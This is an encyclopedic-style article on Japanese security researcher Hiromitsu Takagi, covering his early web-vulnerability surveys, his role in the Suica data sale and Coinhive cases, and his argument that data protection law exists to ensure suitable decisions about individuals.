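# Hiromitsu Takagi (高木浩光): career and public views, from computer security to data protection law

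## Career at AIST and early security research

Hiromitsu Takagi (高木浩光) is a Japanese computer security researcher. He became known for finding faults in everyday websites and services, and later turned to data protection law, where he argues that Japanese scholars have misread the purpose of the rules. He works at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body that traces its origins to a geological survey office of 1882. AIST (2023) describes its mission as tackling social problems through new technology and strengthening Japanese industry.

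Takagi's known posts at AIST have all been in computing, but he was one of two guest speakers on the state of data protection law at a meeting of a government panel on the use of data on 21 January 2025. The other was the secretary-general of the regulator. The minutes, the Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform Council's *第２回データ利活用制度・システム検討会* (2025), also contain a short account of the law.

That law is the 2003 Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). It requires a company to tell people what it will use their data for and to keep the data secure. The company normally needs their consent before it changes the purpose or gives the data to someone else. At first each ministry supervised the companies in its own field. A 2015 amendment created a single independent regulator for business, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), and a 2021 amendment extended its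 powers to national and local government. The PPC's secretary-general told the panel that industry had asked for an independent regulator because the European Union recognises another country's rules as equivalent to its own only if an independent authority enforces them.

To explain to the panel why it should listen to an engineer, Takagi pointed to his archival research. He had spent about three years reading foreign writing on data protection from the late 1960s onwards, including internal papers that the OECD had given him, and had sent the PPC two written opinions. Before he turned to the law, he had also spent years analysing the systems it governs. Much of that work concerned how computers tell one person from another, a question that lawyers would later have to answer too.

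### Posts and training

Takagi's entry in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) lists him at AIST from 2011 to 2013 and again in 2024 and 2025, with the rank of senior researcher from 2013. It gives no degree or earlier employer. Reports that he earned his doctorate at Nagoya Institute of Technology and worked at the Electrotechnical Laboratory, one of AIST's predecessors, are unconfirmed.

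Takagi seems to have started out in distributed computing. *Ninflet* (Takagi, Matsuoka and colleagues, 1998) describes a Java system that spreads a calculation over idle machines across a network. Its first author is very probably the same man, because the name matches and in 2004 he worked in the same field, on the secure programming team of AIST's research centre for grid computing (the pooling of distant computers). That was his affiliation when he taught web developers a set of "iron rules" for building safe applications in *安全なWebアプリ開発の鉄則 2004* (Takagi, 2004). By the end of 2005 he had moved to AIST's Research Center for Information Security. Later papers list him in two successor units, and the January 2025 minutes list him in AIST's Cyber Physical Security Research Center.

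### How websites recognised their users

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, treats every request as a new one. To remember who has logged in, a site issues a long random number at login, called the session ID, and records which user it belongs to. The browser sends the number back with each request, usually in a cookie, a small piece of text it stores for the site, and anyone who sends that number gets access to the account. When Takagi gave the tutorial again a year later, he explained how this system can fail, with examples from his own tests (*安全なWebアプリ開発の鉄則2005*, Takagi 2005).

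Some sites had left out the random number. Takagi opened an account under the name "takagi" at the online shop of a large home-appliance maker and noticed that the shop set only one cookie, which contained only his user name. He wrote down the cookie and the address of the page that followed login, closed the browser to clear the cookie, and checked that the page would no longer open. He then restored the cookie with one line of JavaScript in the address bar and opened the page without a password. He inferred, but did not test, that another customer's name would have opened that customer's account.

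He told the company in February 2001, and over the next year found the same mistake elsewhere. An insurer's members' club and an information site for IT professionals both used consecutive membership numbers, so anyone could have counted through the whole list. A cybersecurity company's mailing service used the subscriber's e-mail address instead. The largest case was a software company's registration page, with an estimated four million users. He estimated that the details of four to five million people were exposed across five sites.

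One site used only weak encryption on the user's e-mail address before putting it in the cookie. It shifted the first character four places along the character table, the second five, the third six and so on, starting again from zero after nine, and put the starting number at the front of the result. Takagi likened this to a cipher from ancient Rome and advised developers to know their limits and use a published algorithm.

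Other shops had a proper session ID but let it leak. They encrypted only the pages for personal details, and a browser sends a cookie with both encrypted and unencrypted requests unless the site has marked it "secure". An eavesdropper on the network could therefore get the session ID from a single unencrypted request. In 2002 Takagi tested online shops that an internet magazine had nominated for a prize. He registered at those with free accounts, copied down his own cookies, deleted them and typed them in again, as a thief would. Of the 22 shops for which he gave results, only two had marked the cookie "secure". The other 20 would have let an eavesdropper read a customer's details. Nine shops could store a credit card, and three of them displayed the card information in full.

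Takagi worked only on his own accounts, which kept him clear of Japan's act against unauthorised access. The act, in force since February 2000, sets a penalty of up to a year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen for getting past an access control with another person's credentials. He placed its text at the front of the 2004 tutorial. Using only his own accounts, he could demonstrate that a fault existed but could only estimate how many people it exposed.

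His widest survey concerned cross-site scripting, a fault that the American security centre CERT/CC had warned about in February 2000. The fault arises when a site copies a visitor's input, such as a search term, into the page it sends back without neutralising the characters that mark program code. An attacker prepares a link to the faulty site with a small script hidden in the search term. When a victim clicks the link, the site includes the script in its page, and the victim's browser runs it as if it were the site's own code. The script can then read the victim's session cookie and send it to the attacker.

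In July 2001 Takagi tested three groups of Japanese sites:

| Group | Sites tested | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the Privacy Mark, a certificate for handling personal information properly | 25 | 17 |
| Shops with a trade association's mark showing that the shop really exists | 25 | 21 |
| Banks (the transaction server itself) | 22 | 17 |

Three more banks had the fault elsewhere on their sites. When he tested the banks again in February 2002, the share with a vulnerable transaction server had fallen from 77 to 59 percent. He counted sites that let a script through but did not check whether an attacker could have taken over a session at each of them, so the figures are better evidence of how common the mistake was than of how much damage it could do. Still, two thirds of the companies with a certificate for careful handling of personal information had made the mistake, which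 suggests that customers could learn little about the code from the certificate.

Takagi blamed the market as much as programmers for insecure websites. On a panel in February 2004, he argued that buyers chose the cheapest contractor because they did not know security faults existed, had no standard for what a safe site should cost and could not write security into a specification (Takagi, 2004, *xSPのセキュリティの未来*). He asked for public statistics on faults and an official body to receive reports of them. By April 2005 the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government-affiliated body, was publishing quarterly figures on the reports it received. Takagi (2006) told developers in *安全なWebアプリ開発の鉄則2006* that the economy ministry had also commissioned a study, led by AIST, towards security guidelines for web applications.

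### Fake sites and a login that gives nothing away

Takagi also objected to the way many Japanese banks opened their login pages in a window without an address bar. The address is the only thing on the screen that shows whose site it is, because a thief can copy everything else. He raised the matter in a lecture at the Bank of Japan's research institute in February 2002. In May 2003 a trade magazine found that 32 of 144 banks hid the bar. Most of the large banks had stopped by about November 2004. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Takagi, since by then the press had taken up the subject and phishing, the luring of customers to fake sites, had spread quickly in Britain and America.

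Encrypting the connection does not stop phishing. A customer who lands on a fake bank can have a perfectly well encrypted connection to the thief. A group at AIST therefore set out to change the login itself. Oiwa, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Mutual Authentication Protocol for HTTP*, specified a method by which the browser and the server each prove that they know the password, or a record derived from it, without sending it. Oiwa and colleagues were six authors in all, with Hiromitsu Takagi third. A first login runs as follows:

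1. The browser asks for a page in the ordinary way.
2. The server refuses and asks for mutual authentication.
3. The user enters a name and password. The browser keeps the password to itself and sends the name, together with a value for a cryptographic key exchange.
4. The server looks up its record of that user and replies with a value of its own.
5. Each side calculates a "session secret" from the exchanged values and its own password-based credential. The two results agree only if both credentials come from the same password.
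6. The browser sends a check value derived from its secret, and the server compares it with what its own secret would give.
7. If they match, the server sends the page along with a check value of its own. The browser has to verify this before it processes anything else in the reply.

A fake site fails at step 5 because it has no record of the user. It can claim that the login succeeded, which would be enough with an ordinary password form, but it cannot produce the value in step 7, so the browser must ignore the page. The thief also cannot use the messages to test guesses at the password. That is possible with an older method, Digest authentication, which sends a scrambled form of the password. A fast computer can try billions of candidates until one gives the same result.

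Oiwa, Watanabe and colleagues (2009), who then included a co-author from Yahoo! Japan, intended the protocol to become an internet standard when they wrote an August 2009 draft of *Mutual Authentication Protocol for HTTP*. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes such standards, issued it in April 2017 as RFC 8120, but with the status "Experimental", meaning it is for trial and evaluation. The protocol also depends on browser makers, who would have to show the result of the login in a way that no web page can imitate. Otherwise, a fake site can display an ordinary form, and a user who does not notice the difference will type the password into it.

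### Phone identifiers

Takagi warned against the fixed subscriber IDs of Japanese mobile phones, or *keitai* IDs. Unlike a session ID, which is random, temporary and meaningless to other sites, a handset's keitai ID stayed the same across visits and across unrelated sites. Two unconnected companies could compare their records and find the same person in both, and if one had the customer's name, the other could learn it. Because so many sites received the number, it was also useless as a secret, and a site that accepted it as proof of identity would repeat the appliance shop's mistake.

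The question of whether the law should protect the number even though it is not a name led Takagi into legal research. From 2011 to 2013 he took part in a project on public and private identifiers under Masatomo Suzuki, a law professor at Niigata University. NII lists the grant under "new fields of law", and the keywords listed for Takagi include *keitai* ID, the national "My Number" and Suica, the railway card whose data would soon cause a public dispute. By 2013 he was giving talks that proposed amendments to the statute. According to the profile *Masatomo Suzuki*, Suzuki went on to head the Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems (JILIS), where Takagi would also have a role.

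### The diary

Takagi also writes for the public on a personal blog, 高木浩光@自宅の日記 ("Hiromitsu Takagi at home: diary"). Anyone who publishes security faults has to decide whether to name the site, since doing so can help attackers. In his 2005 tutorial, he identified the companies with the cookie fault only by industry and gave the date he had contacted each one. He named organizations more freely when the information was of little use to an attacker. For example, he listed four prefectures, Yamanashi, Toyama, Ibaraki and Tokushima, that ran public services under web addresses that citizens had no particular reason to trust.

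Operators did not always understand what he told them. In February 2003 the organisers of RSA Conference 2003 Japan, a security conference, sent him a login for their speakers' site, and he found that it could be bypassed through the page address. They replied that they had added a guard to the page, but Takagi found that it blocked only one of the two usual types of request. Their next repair checked which page the visitor's browser reported coming from, which a user can falsify. He wrote again, and the third repair worked. He could be blunt about contractors. Some had defended the missing address bars by saying that the client's specification required them, and he advised clients to drop incompetent firms.

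He works from official texts on legal subjects in much the same way. In *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR*, an entry dated 11 February 2026 in English and French, Takagi (2026) criticises the French data protection authority, the CNIL, for its reading of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. He quotes the CNIL's guidance, then traces the rule behind it through the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced to a 1997 recommendation of the Council of Europe, comparing the wording at each stage. He notes that one troublesome sentence is missing from a Council text of 20 November 2015 but present in a compromise text of 15 December. He first allows that the CNIL may only have been paraphrasing the regulation, but abandons that explanation when he reaches a passage on machine learning that it cannot account for.

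## The move into law: criminal cases, the Suica data sale and JILIS

From 2010, Japanese police, ministries and courts dealt with several cases that depended on technical questions like those Takagi had been studying.

### The Okazaki library affair

In March 2010 a software engineer in Okazaki wrote a program that fetched the list of new arrivals from the public library's website once a day. He borrowed about a hundred books a year and found the library's own page for new arrivals hard to use. The program helped him reserve books that few people were waiting for and pointed him to Amazon for those with long waiting lists. The library's site had problems, and the police arrested him.

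Whether he had done anything wrong depended on what had caused the trouble. Flooding a server with requests may be an attack, but if the server fails under a load that any decent system would handle, its builder is at fault. Takagi reportedly blamed the library's software, which came from Mitsubishi Electric Information Systems (MDIS), though the details of his part in the affair are unconfirmed. The library eventually accepted the same explanation, and in November 2010 its director withdrew earlier statements that the system had no defect and that MDIS bore no responsibility. The city and MDIS also cancelled a five-year contract they had signed in September. MDIS paid the penalty and agreed to maintain the old system for free until a replacement arrived in 2013.

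### First legal publications

The next year Takagi joined Masatomo Suzuki's project on identifiers. Suzuki had worked for the internet provider Nifty before he became a law professor in 2005. According to Digital Garage's *Masatomo Suzuki LL.M., Ph.D*, he had also helped create the Privacy Mark, the certificate whose holders had done badly in Takagi's 2001 survey of websites.

In 2013, Takagi and Suzuki wrote an article for *Business Law Journal* on the legal risks of apps that send out users' data and mislead them about what the apps do. NII also lists talks by Takagi on the national ID number, "My Number" (2011), the ethics of services that affect privacy (2012) and the use of camera images (2013). The title of another 2013 talk translates as "Rethinking identifiability and a proposal for amending the law". Identifiability, meaning whether data points to a particular person, soon became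 a subject of public debate.

### The Suica data sale

Suica is the prepaid card that passengers of East Japan Railway (JR東日本, "JR East") touch to the ticket gate. It had about 42 million users in 2013, according to Global Voices' *Japanese Railway to Sell Customers' E-Ticket Data* (2013). On 27 June that year, the electronics company Hitachi announced that it would use Suica records to produce paid reports on railway stations. A shop chain choosing a site could learn the age and sex of a station's users, when they came and how long they stayed. Hitachi would also estimate from typical travel patterns whether people lived or worked near the station, as NLI Research Institute (2013) explained.

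JR East altered the records before it supplied them in July. JR東日本 (2015) and NLI Research Institute give the details:

| In JR East's records | In the data for Hitachi |
|---|---|
| Name and telephone number | Removed |
| Shop purchases | Removed |
| Date of birth | Year and month only |
| Suica ID number | Replaced by a different number, irreversibly |
| Sex | Included |
| Stations, date and time, rail fare | Included |

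Hitachi could not recover the old card number from the new one. But each card kept a single new number, so all its journeys remained linked. Hitachi needed that link to tell a commuter's home station from her work station, which a single journey does not show. The same link makes it possible to find a person in the data without a name.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the data contains these four cards:

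| New number | Monday morning | Tuesday evening | Wednesday afternoon | Saturday morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7041 | Mitaka to Tokyo | Tokyo to Mitaka | none | Mitaka to Chiba |
| 2968 | Mitaka to Tokyo | Tokyo to Ueno | none | Mitaka to Omiya |
| 5573 | Mitaka to Tokyo | Tokyo to Ueno | Tokyo to Shinanomachi | Mitaka to Yokohama |
| 8310 | Ueno to Tokyo | Tokyo to Ueno | none | Ueno to Yokohama |

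A man with access to the data wants to find a colleague's record in it. He knows she commutes from Mitaka, which rules out card 8310. They had dinner in Ueno on Tuesday, which rules out 7041. She mentioned a trip to Yokohama on Saturday, which leaves only 5573. He can now read the rest of her record, including a Wednesday visit to Shinanomachi, a station beside a large hospital.

The method still works with many more cards. Say 10,000 people make the same commute at the same hour. If their birthdays are spread evenly over 60 years, there are 60 × 12 × 2 = 1,440 combinations of birth year, birth month and sex, so about seven of the 10,000 share any one combination. If one commuter in a hundred also made a particular Saturday journey, the expected number of other people who match on everything is about 0.07. Real passengers are less evenly spread, but birth year and month, sex and two journeys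 would often be enough to identify someone. A simulation for a government panel, based on passenger statistics for greater Tokyo, likewise found that a short travel history could identify an individual after names were removed and card numbers replaced.

The legal position was less clear. Under the APPI, information about a living person is personal if it identifies that person by itself or can easily be checked against other information to identify them. JR East still had its original records, with names, and could have matched a journey in Hitachi's copy to one in those records by station and time, whatever had happened to the card number. Hitachi did not have the originals and would have needed outside knowledge, such as the colleague had in the example. Whether the data was personal therefore depended on whether the test applied to the company that supplied it or the one that received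 it.

CIO reported in July 2013 that the announcement had drawn little attention until prominent bloggers took it up. It is unconfirmed whether Takagi was one of them, and his exact objections that summer are hard to establish, but his earlier warning about phone identifiers applies fairly directly to Suica. In 2014 he co-wrote a conference paper with nine others whose title means "Beyond the illusion of complete anonymisation". That title and his talk on identifiability suggest that he thought removing names was an inadequate test and wanted the statute changed.

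JR East first responded that it had followed the intent of the law and handled the data strictly. In JR東日本's *Suica に関するデータの社外への提供について* (2013), published on 25 July, it apologised, but for not having told customers in advance. The transport ministry accepted the company's position on whether the data was personal information, which was the point in dispute, and declined to investigate. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an official explained that the company had told the ministry the data was not personal information because it contained no names or addresses. The communications ministry, however, set up a team to study the matter.

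JR East suspended the supply of data and in September 2013 appointed an outside panel of four, first chaired by Masao Horibe, an emeritus professor who had worked on Japanese privacy policy since the early 1980s. Takagi gave his talk on identifiability at a study group named after Horibe, and in 2013 he shared a conference platform with another panel member, the law professor Shizuo Fujiwara. The panel's interim report described the data as potentially useful to society as a whole but called for particular care towards the passengers, and JR East accepted that it had shown too little consideration for them (JR東日本, *Suica に関するデータの社外への提供についての有識者会議「中間とりまとめ」受領について*, 2014).

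### The 2015 amendment

While JR East's panel was meeting, the government was preparing to amend the APPI, and Horibe chaired the main panel on the amendment as well. The simulation with Tokyo passenger statistics came from this government panel, so the lawmakers' advisers were considering a problem very similar to the Suica data sale.

The 2015 amendment created a category called "anonymously processed information", and companies that process records into this form do not have to treat them as personal information. The amendment also added "individual identification codes" to the definition of personal information, so a code could count even without a name. These changes addressed both sides of the Suica dispute, in which businesses wanted to know when they could share detailed records and critics objected that a record can point to someone without naming them.

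The Suica data sale was only one influence on the amendment. In a doctoral thesis on the history of the law, Eiko Sekiguchi (2024) argues that pressure from the European Union, and its effect on American policy, also helped produce the new category. Japanese businesses had also been asking for easier use of data. Takagi was one of many people making proposals, so no one can now measure how much his contributed.

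JR East did not resume supplying the data when the amendment passed. Its panel advised it to reconsider the question under the new law, and the company announced that the suspension would continue (JR東日本, *Suica に関するデータの社外への提供について*, 2015). When it returned to the market in May 2022, it sold statistics. JR東日本 (2022) describes station reports that group passengers by the hour and by ten-year age band, mostly as daily averages over a month. The company gives counts in units of 50 and hides any below 30. A buyer of these reports cannot follow a card from one journey to the next, and an unusual trip like the Wednesday visit in the example is either counted in a total or left out. Passengers can also have their data excluded, and JR East still honours requests it has received since 2013.

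### JILIS

Suzuki became chair of a new research institute, 情報法制研究所 (JILIS), in 2016. Its founders wanted academics to work with politicians, officials, industry and the public on proposals for information law, which they defined broadly enough to include engineering and economics. The institute's official English name is unconfirmed. Digital Garage gives it as "Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems", which fits the initials, but a few lines later calls what seems to be the same body "Institute for Information Law".

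Takagi was a director (理事) of JILIS by April 2018. An emergency proposal, JILIS (2018), *著作権侵害サイトのブロッキング要請に関する緊急提言*, lists him with that title among its supporters. The date of his appointment and any later title are unconfirmed.

The government was considering asking internet providers to block three websites that infringed copyright. In the proposal, a task force of JILIS lawyers, which did not include Takagi, objected that a provider can block a site only by checking where every customer is trying to go. The Japanese constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and a provider that breaches it commits a crime. The government planned to rely on necessity, the defence for someone who breaks the law to avert a present danger. The task force doubted that this defence would hold, because it was unclear whether the police and the copyright owners had tried other remedies, and because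 a property right does not obviously outweigh the privacy of all internet users. It also argued that a measure this serious needed a statute.

Part of the argument was about the lookup a browser makes before it opens a page, when it asks a name server to turn the site's name into a numerical address. Some people argued that this lookup was not part of the communication, so a provider could interfere with it freely. JILIS answered that users do not distinguish between the lookup and what follows, and that the lookup also reveals which site they are visiting.

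### The Coinhive prosecution

Meanwhile the police had taken an interest in another ordinary piece of web technology. In September 2017 the operator of a Japanese site about songs made with singing-synthesis software read that cryptocurrency could replace advertising as a source of income. He signed up for a service called Coinhive, which worked as follows:

1. Coinhive gave the operator a short script and a key that identified him.
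2. He put both into the code of his site.
3. When someone opened the site, the visitor's browser ran the script without asking.
4. The visitor's computer then performed calculations that help to confirm transactions in the cryptocurrency Monero, work known as mining.
5. If this earned a reward, Coinhive kept 30 percent and the operator received 70 percent. The visitor got nothing.

The operator set the script to use only part of the processor's capacity. Visitors' machines used slightly more electricity and ran a little slower, but not enough for people to notice. On 30 October someone told him that mining without consent looked like a very grey area. He replied that he disagreed but would look into asking for permission, and left the script running until 8 November.

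Prosecutors charged him with storing a computer virus, legally termed an "electromagnetic record of unauthorised commands". A 2011 amendment to the penal code had made it a crime to keep one for use on other people's computers. To qualify, a program must act against the user's intention and also be improper, meaning that society would not tolerate it. The defence argued that visitors implicitly consent to scripts because most websites run them without asking, and that this script neither damaged computers nor stole information.

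Takagi testified as an expert witness, reportedly for the defence, on how Coinhive related to the offence. The Information Processing Society of Japan (2019) confirms the testimony in its notice of a talk, *いわゆるマイニングスクリプトと不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪*, which he gave with the defence lawyer, Hirano (平野敬), after the first verdict.

The Yokohama District Court acquitted the operator on 27 March 2019. It found that the script acted against visitors' intentions, because they had no way of knowing about it, but the court had reasonable doubt about whether the script was improper. The income could help maintain a site that visitors liked, the script burdened their computers about as much as advertising did, and internet users were divided about such scripts. The court also thought it excessive to move straight to criminal punishment when no authority had issued a warning.

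On 7 February 2020 the Tokyo High Court (2020) reversed the verdict and fined him 100,000 yen. It reasoned that visitors accept the programs they need to view a page, but mining has nothing to do with viewing one. In the court's view, visitors would clearly not agree to lend their machines for someone else's profit with no notice and no chance to refuse. The judges also rejected the comparison with advertising, since visitors can see an advertisement. They held that the divided opinion among users counted against the script, because the script left users no choice. Low electricity consumption did not help his case, because the court held that the offence lay in using the machines without permission.

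The argument about choice is the best part of the High Court's reasoning, and it resembles the complaint about Suica, where passengers also had no notice. But criminal law is a severe remedy for a lack of notice. Taro Yamada, a member of parliament, took up that concern. In *デジタル敗戦の一因か*, his office (2022) placed Coinhive in a series of investigations that it believed had discouraged innovation. One concerned a page that displayed endless pop-up messages, and prosecutors dropped that case in May 2019. Yukihiko Ueno notes in *コインハイブ事件と不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪* that other people accused over mining scripts had already accepted fines in summary proceedings.

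The operator appealed. Kazuhiko Oishi, a constitutional lawyer, submitted an opinion on his behalf, later published as *「コインハイブ事件」に含まれる憲法上の争点*. Oishi argued that the offence was open to challenge as too vague, and that the court could in any case read it narrowly enough to exclude this script. On 20 January 2022 the Supreme Court acquitted the operator. It agreed with both lower courts that the script acted against visitors' intentions, but held that it was not improper.

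This was the Supreme Court's first test for deciding which programs fall under the offence, and Yutaro Mieno, in *不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪をめぐる一考察*, finds it still unclear. He attributes this to the idea that the offence protects the public's trust in programs, and thinks the legislature should rebuild the offence around information security. It is also hard to say how much Takagi's testimony affected the outcome, since the High Court's summary of the first judgment sets out the reasons for the acquittal without mentioning him.

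Takagi has since joined a second publicly funded legal project, again as a member rather than its head. It runs from 2024 to 2027 under Kazuhiro Tsuchida at Waseda University and covers competition law and the regulation of digital platforms and AI.

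## What he says data protection law is for, and who disagrees

Takagi has set out his theory in a series of articles whose title means "From personal information protection to personal data protection". In the earlier parts, he uses the drafting history of the APPI to work out what "personal information" means in it. In the later parts, the tenth of which appeared in 2025, he looks for the law's purpose in fifty years of American and European writing. He gave a short version in his slides for the January 2025 panel.

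In Takagi's view, the law's purpose is to protect people from unsuitable decisions that organisations make about them by processing data, not to protect information. He points out that Article 1 of the APPI states its purpose as protecting "the rights and interests of individuals", and that the GDPR's title refers to protecting natural persons with regard to the processing of their data. The phrase "data protection" comes from the German *Datenschutz*, which became established in the 1970s. German has a separate word, *Datensicherheit*, for keeping data secure. Takagi thinks the phrase has misled people ever since, and would prefer to call the APPI a law on the proper processing of data.

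He uses "a decision about an individual" to mean treating one person differently from others on the basis of data about them. A bank makes such a decision when it sets a customer's credit limit, but a shop that counts its customers by age group does not, because nothing happens to any particular customer as a result.

### Three layers of interests

Takagi sorts the interests that the law serves into three layers:

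| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Core | Suitable decisions about individuals |
| Instrumental | Seeing one's data, having it corrected, stopping its use |
| Secondary | Confidentiality, refusing direct marketing, knowing what others have recorded, a private sphere |

A decision is suitable if both its data and its logic are suitable. Each item of data must be relevant to the decision's purpose, and as accurate, complete and up to date as that purpose requires. The formula and criteria that turn the data into a result must also be sound.

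The instrumental interests are legal rights, but they exist to support the core. The person affected by a bad decision is often the first to suspect that something is wrong. She can ask to see the data and have false items corrected or irrelevant ones taken out of use. The same rules also serve the secondary interests, though those are not the reason for the rules. For example, a patient can use the right of access to get a copy of her medical chart even if she has no complaint about a decision.

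Takagi ranks the interests to settle which data the law should cover. If confidentiality were the main aim, he told the panel, the law's scope would have no obvious limit. With suitable decisions as the main aim, the law should cover organised data that someone could use to treat individuals differently. On this view, it extends to trivial and even public facts because any fact in a database can become the basis of an unfair decision, and pseudonymised data, such as the Suica records, should stay covered. A face that a self-driving car's sensor happens to capture would fall outside the law, as long as nobody organises the data by person.

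In the earlier Suica example, the man finds his colleague's record and reads about her visit to Shinanomachi. He makes no decision about her in Takagi's sense, but most people would still say that he has wronged her. Takagi can answer that the duty to keep data secure covers such cases, but his ranking requires him to treat her injury as secondary.

### Why limits on purpose and sharing are means

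Takagi derives two of the APPI's main rules, the limit on purpose and the limit on sharing, from the core interest. Suppose a school keeps attendance records to decide which pupils need help. The records suit that decision, but they would probably not suit an employer's choice between job applicants ten years later. A limit on purpose prevents this kind of reuse. A limit on sharing guards against it when nobody knows what the recipient will do with the data, and the duty of security follows because a leak would defeat the limit on sharing.

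On this account, people have no right in itself to insist that their data never be shared without consent. Claiming such a right, in Takagi's words, mistakes the means for the end. The law can permit the sharing if it can guarantee in another way that nobody will use the data to make decisions about individuals, as with statistics.

He therefore says the APPI overregulates by generally requiring consent to share data, and he disputes the common belief in Japan that the GDPR is stricter on this point. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six grounds for processing data. Others include performing a contract and pursuing a legitimate interest.

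### Relevance and the lender

Takagi's main example is a moneylender that works out each customer's favorite genre of music from their listening history and sets their credit limit accordingly. The lender has found that fans of a certain genre are less likely to repay. Takagi holds that the decision is unfair even if the finding is true, because musical taste has nothing to do with creditworthiness and so fails the relevance principle. He borrows the British data protection regulator's explanation that relevant data has a "rational link" to the purpose, and holds that merely helping to predict the outcome is not such a link.

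In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers prefer the genre, and 6 percent of them fail to repay, compared with 3 percent of everyone else. A lender that ignores this correlation will lose some money. But if the lender halves the limit of all 1,000, it penalises 940 people who would have repaid.

But that alone cannot be the objection. Suppose another 1,000 customers missed a payment last year and 20 percent of them fail to repay this year. A lower limit for this group penalises 800 people who would have repaid, yet hardly anyone would call it unfair. The difference must be in how the information relates to repayment. Unlike a taste in music, a missed payment is an earlier case of what the lender is worried about, and the customer could have avoided it by paying.

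Many cases fall in between. A lender might notice that some customers play music at four in the morning, infer that they work night shifts, and argue that shift workers have irregular incomes. Income is clearly relevant to credit, but it is hard to say whether this makes the listening history relevant too. A determined lender could make a similar argument for almost any correlation.

Takagi wants the PPC to decide which links are rational. He wants the statute to state the relevance principle and give people a right to stop decisions that breach it, with the regulator stepping in where they cannot protect themselves. He is particularly concerned about schools, because a child's consent means little. He also argues that countries wanted independent data protection authorities in the 1970s to judge relevance. In 1977, an American commission recommended that a public body judge whether an item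 of information was irrelevant or unnecessary to the decision it was used for.

This settles who decides but provides little law for them to apply. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer on the panel, said that broad standards of this kind generally leave companies unsure what is forbidden, which makes them too cautious, and are hard for the regulator to enforce. He said the APPI's ban on improper use already had these problems. The PPC could reduce them by publishing guidance for each industry, but it would then be making many contestable judgments about fairness, and the phrase "rational link" would not make those judgments any easier.

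The principle also needs a definite purpose to measure the data against. Joji Shishido, a constitutional scholar at the University of Tokyo, asked Takagi how it would work inside a company. Takagi replied that private companies may currently list all their data and purposes together, whereas government bodies must define a separate file for each task. He proposed that companies could choose to define their files task by task and, in return, share data more easily, while the rest would stay under the strict limits. The proposal is sensible because a purpose as broad as "our business activities" gives no way to judge whether an item is relevant.

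### The parallel with equality before the law

Takagi supports the relevance principle with an argument from constitutional law. A statute that treats some citizens differently from others does not breach equality if the difference is reasonable. He takes the traditional American test for this, which asks whether the statute has a legitimate purpose and whether the distinction is rationally related to it, and matches it to data processing:

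| Equality before the law | Data protection |
|---|---|
| A statute divides citizens into groups | An organisation sorts people by processing data |
| The purpose of the distinction | The purpose of the decision |
| The characteristic that divides the groups | The item of data |
| The characteristic must relate to the purpose | The item must be relevant to the purpose |

"Discrimination" here means an unreasonable distinction, whether or not anyone feels hatred or contempt, so the lender discriminates against the genre's fans even though it has nothing against them. The parallel also gives Takagi a reason to confine the law to systematic processing. A company that runs everyone's data through the same program has something like a legislature's power over them, unlike a person who forms a private opinion of a neighbour.

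The comparison explains well why irrelevant data is a matter of justice as well as accuracy. It helps less with the lender, because American courts usually apply this test leniently and accept generalisations that are only roughly true. A lender with solid repayment figures might well pass it, so Takagi needs a stricter standard than the one he borrows.

### The historical evidence

Takagi traces the relevance principle to the United States and believes that Japanese scholars overlooked it for fifty years. In 1973 an advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) published a report on computer records. Its safeguards required organisations to keep data accurate, complete, timely and pertinent enough to ensure fair decisions about people's rights, opportunities and benefits. The committee also warned against "statistical stereotyping", the assumption that each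 member of a group will behave as statistics predict for the group. The Privacy Act of 1974, which bound federal agencies, changed "pertinent" to "relevant".

He finds the same idea in two European writers. Paul Sieghart, a barrister who worked for Britain's first data protection act, wrote in 1976 that a system posed little risk to privacy if it used the right data for the right purpose and gave the right information to the right people. Sieghart counted data as right only if it was relevant. Jon Bing, a Norwegian professor who took part in the OECD's work, defined data protection as protecting people's interests when others use their data in decisions that may affect them.

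Under the OECD guidelines of 1980, on which Japan officially based the APPI, an organisation's personal data should be relevant to its intended use. According to Takagi, JIPDEC, an information-industry body, translated this into Japanese as a rule that data should be used within the scope of its purpose. If the lender tells customers that it will use their listening history to set credit limits, it stays within its purpose and so satisfies the translated rule, but it still breaches the original.

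Takagi (2023), in *Towards a Regulation for Personal Data Protection rather than for Personal Information*, compared the wording of the main texts, from the HEW report to the GDPR. All of them have a relevance requirement or an equivalent, which the Japanese statutes of 1988 and 2003 lack. This is his strongest historical finding, and it holds whether or not the translation caused the omission.

His ranking of the interests has less support. Bing listed confidentiality and openness alongside the interest in good decisions, without ranking them below it. The American commission of 1977 also had three aims: less intrusion, more fairness and respect for expectations of confidentiality. Takagi told the panel that the division into core and secondary interests was his own analysis. His opponents can also quote the HEW report. One of its five main principles is that people must be able to prevent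 information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

### The dispute over control

The view that Takagi wants Japan to abandon is the right to control one's information, the theory that data protection exists to let people decide how others use information about them. It is associated with the constitutional scholar Koji Sato. At the end of 2024 the PPC put the disagreement to 11 experts and 17 organisations. It asked how the law should weigh four risks:

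- (A) someone evaluates people from their data and acts on the result
- (B) someone uses the data to approach them, for instance to sell them something
- (C) others learn what they want to keep private
- (D) they cannot control their data as they wish

Takagi answered that A was the core, B and C were secondary, and D was outside the law's purpose. Most of the others wanted a balance of all four, according to the PPC's summary.

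Ryoji Mori, a lawyer, disagreed with Takagi most directly. Takagi quotes him as saying that the person's involvement is "not merely a means" but an important element of the proper handling required by Article 3 of the APPI, under which organisations must handle personal information carefully, out of respect for the individual. On Mori's reading, a company that leaves people out fails to respect them, even if its decisions are sound. He accepted that people have limited ability to supervise companies, but did not think this was a reason to stop involving them. In his own slides for the same government panel, he added that businesses and consumers have clearly opposed interests in personal information, so it is risky to let a company judge for itself when it may do without consent.

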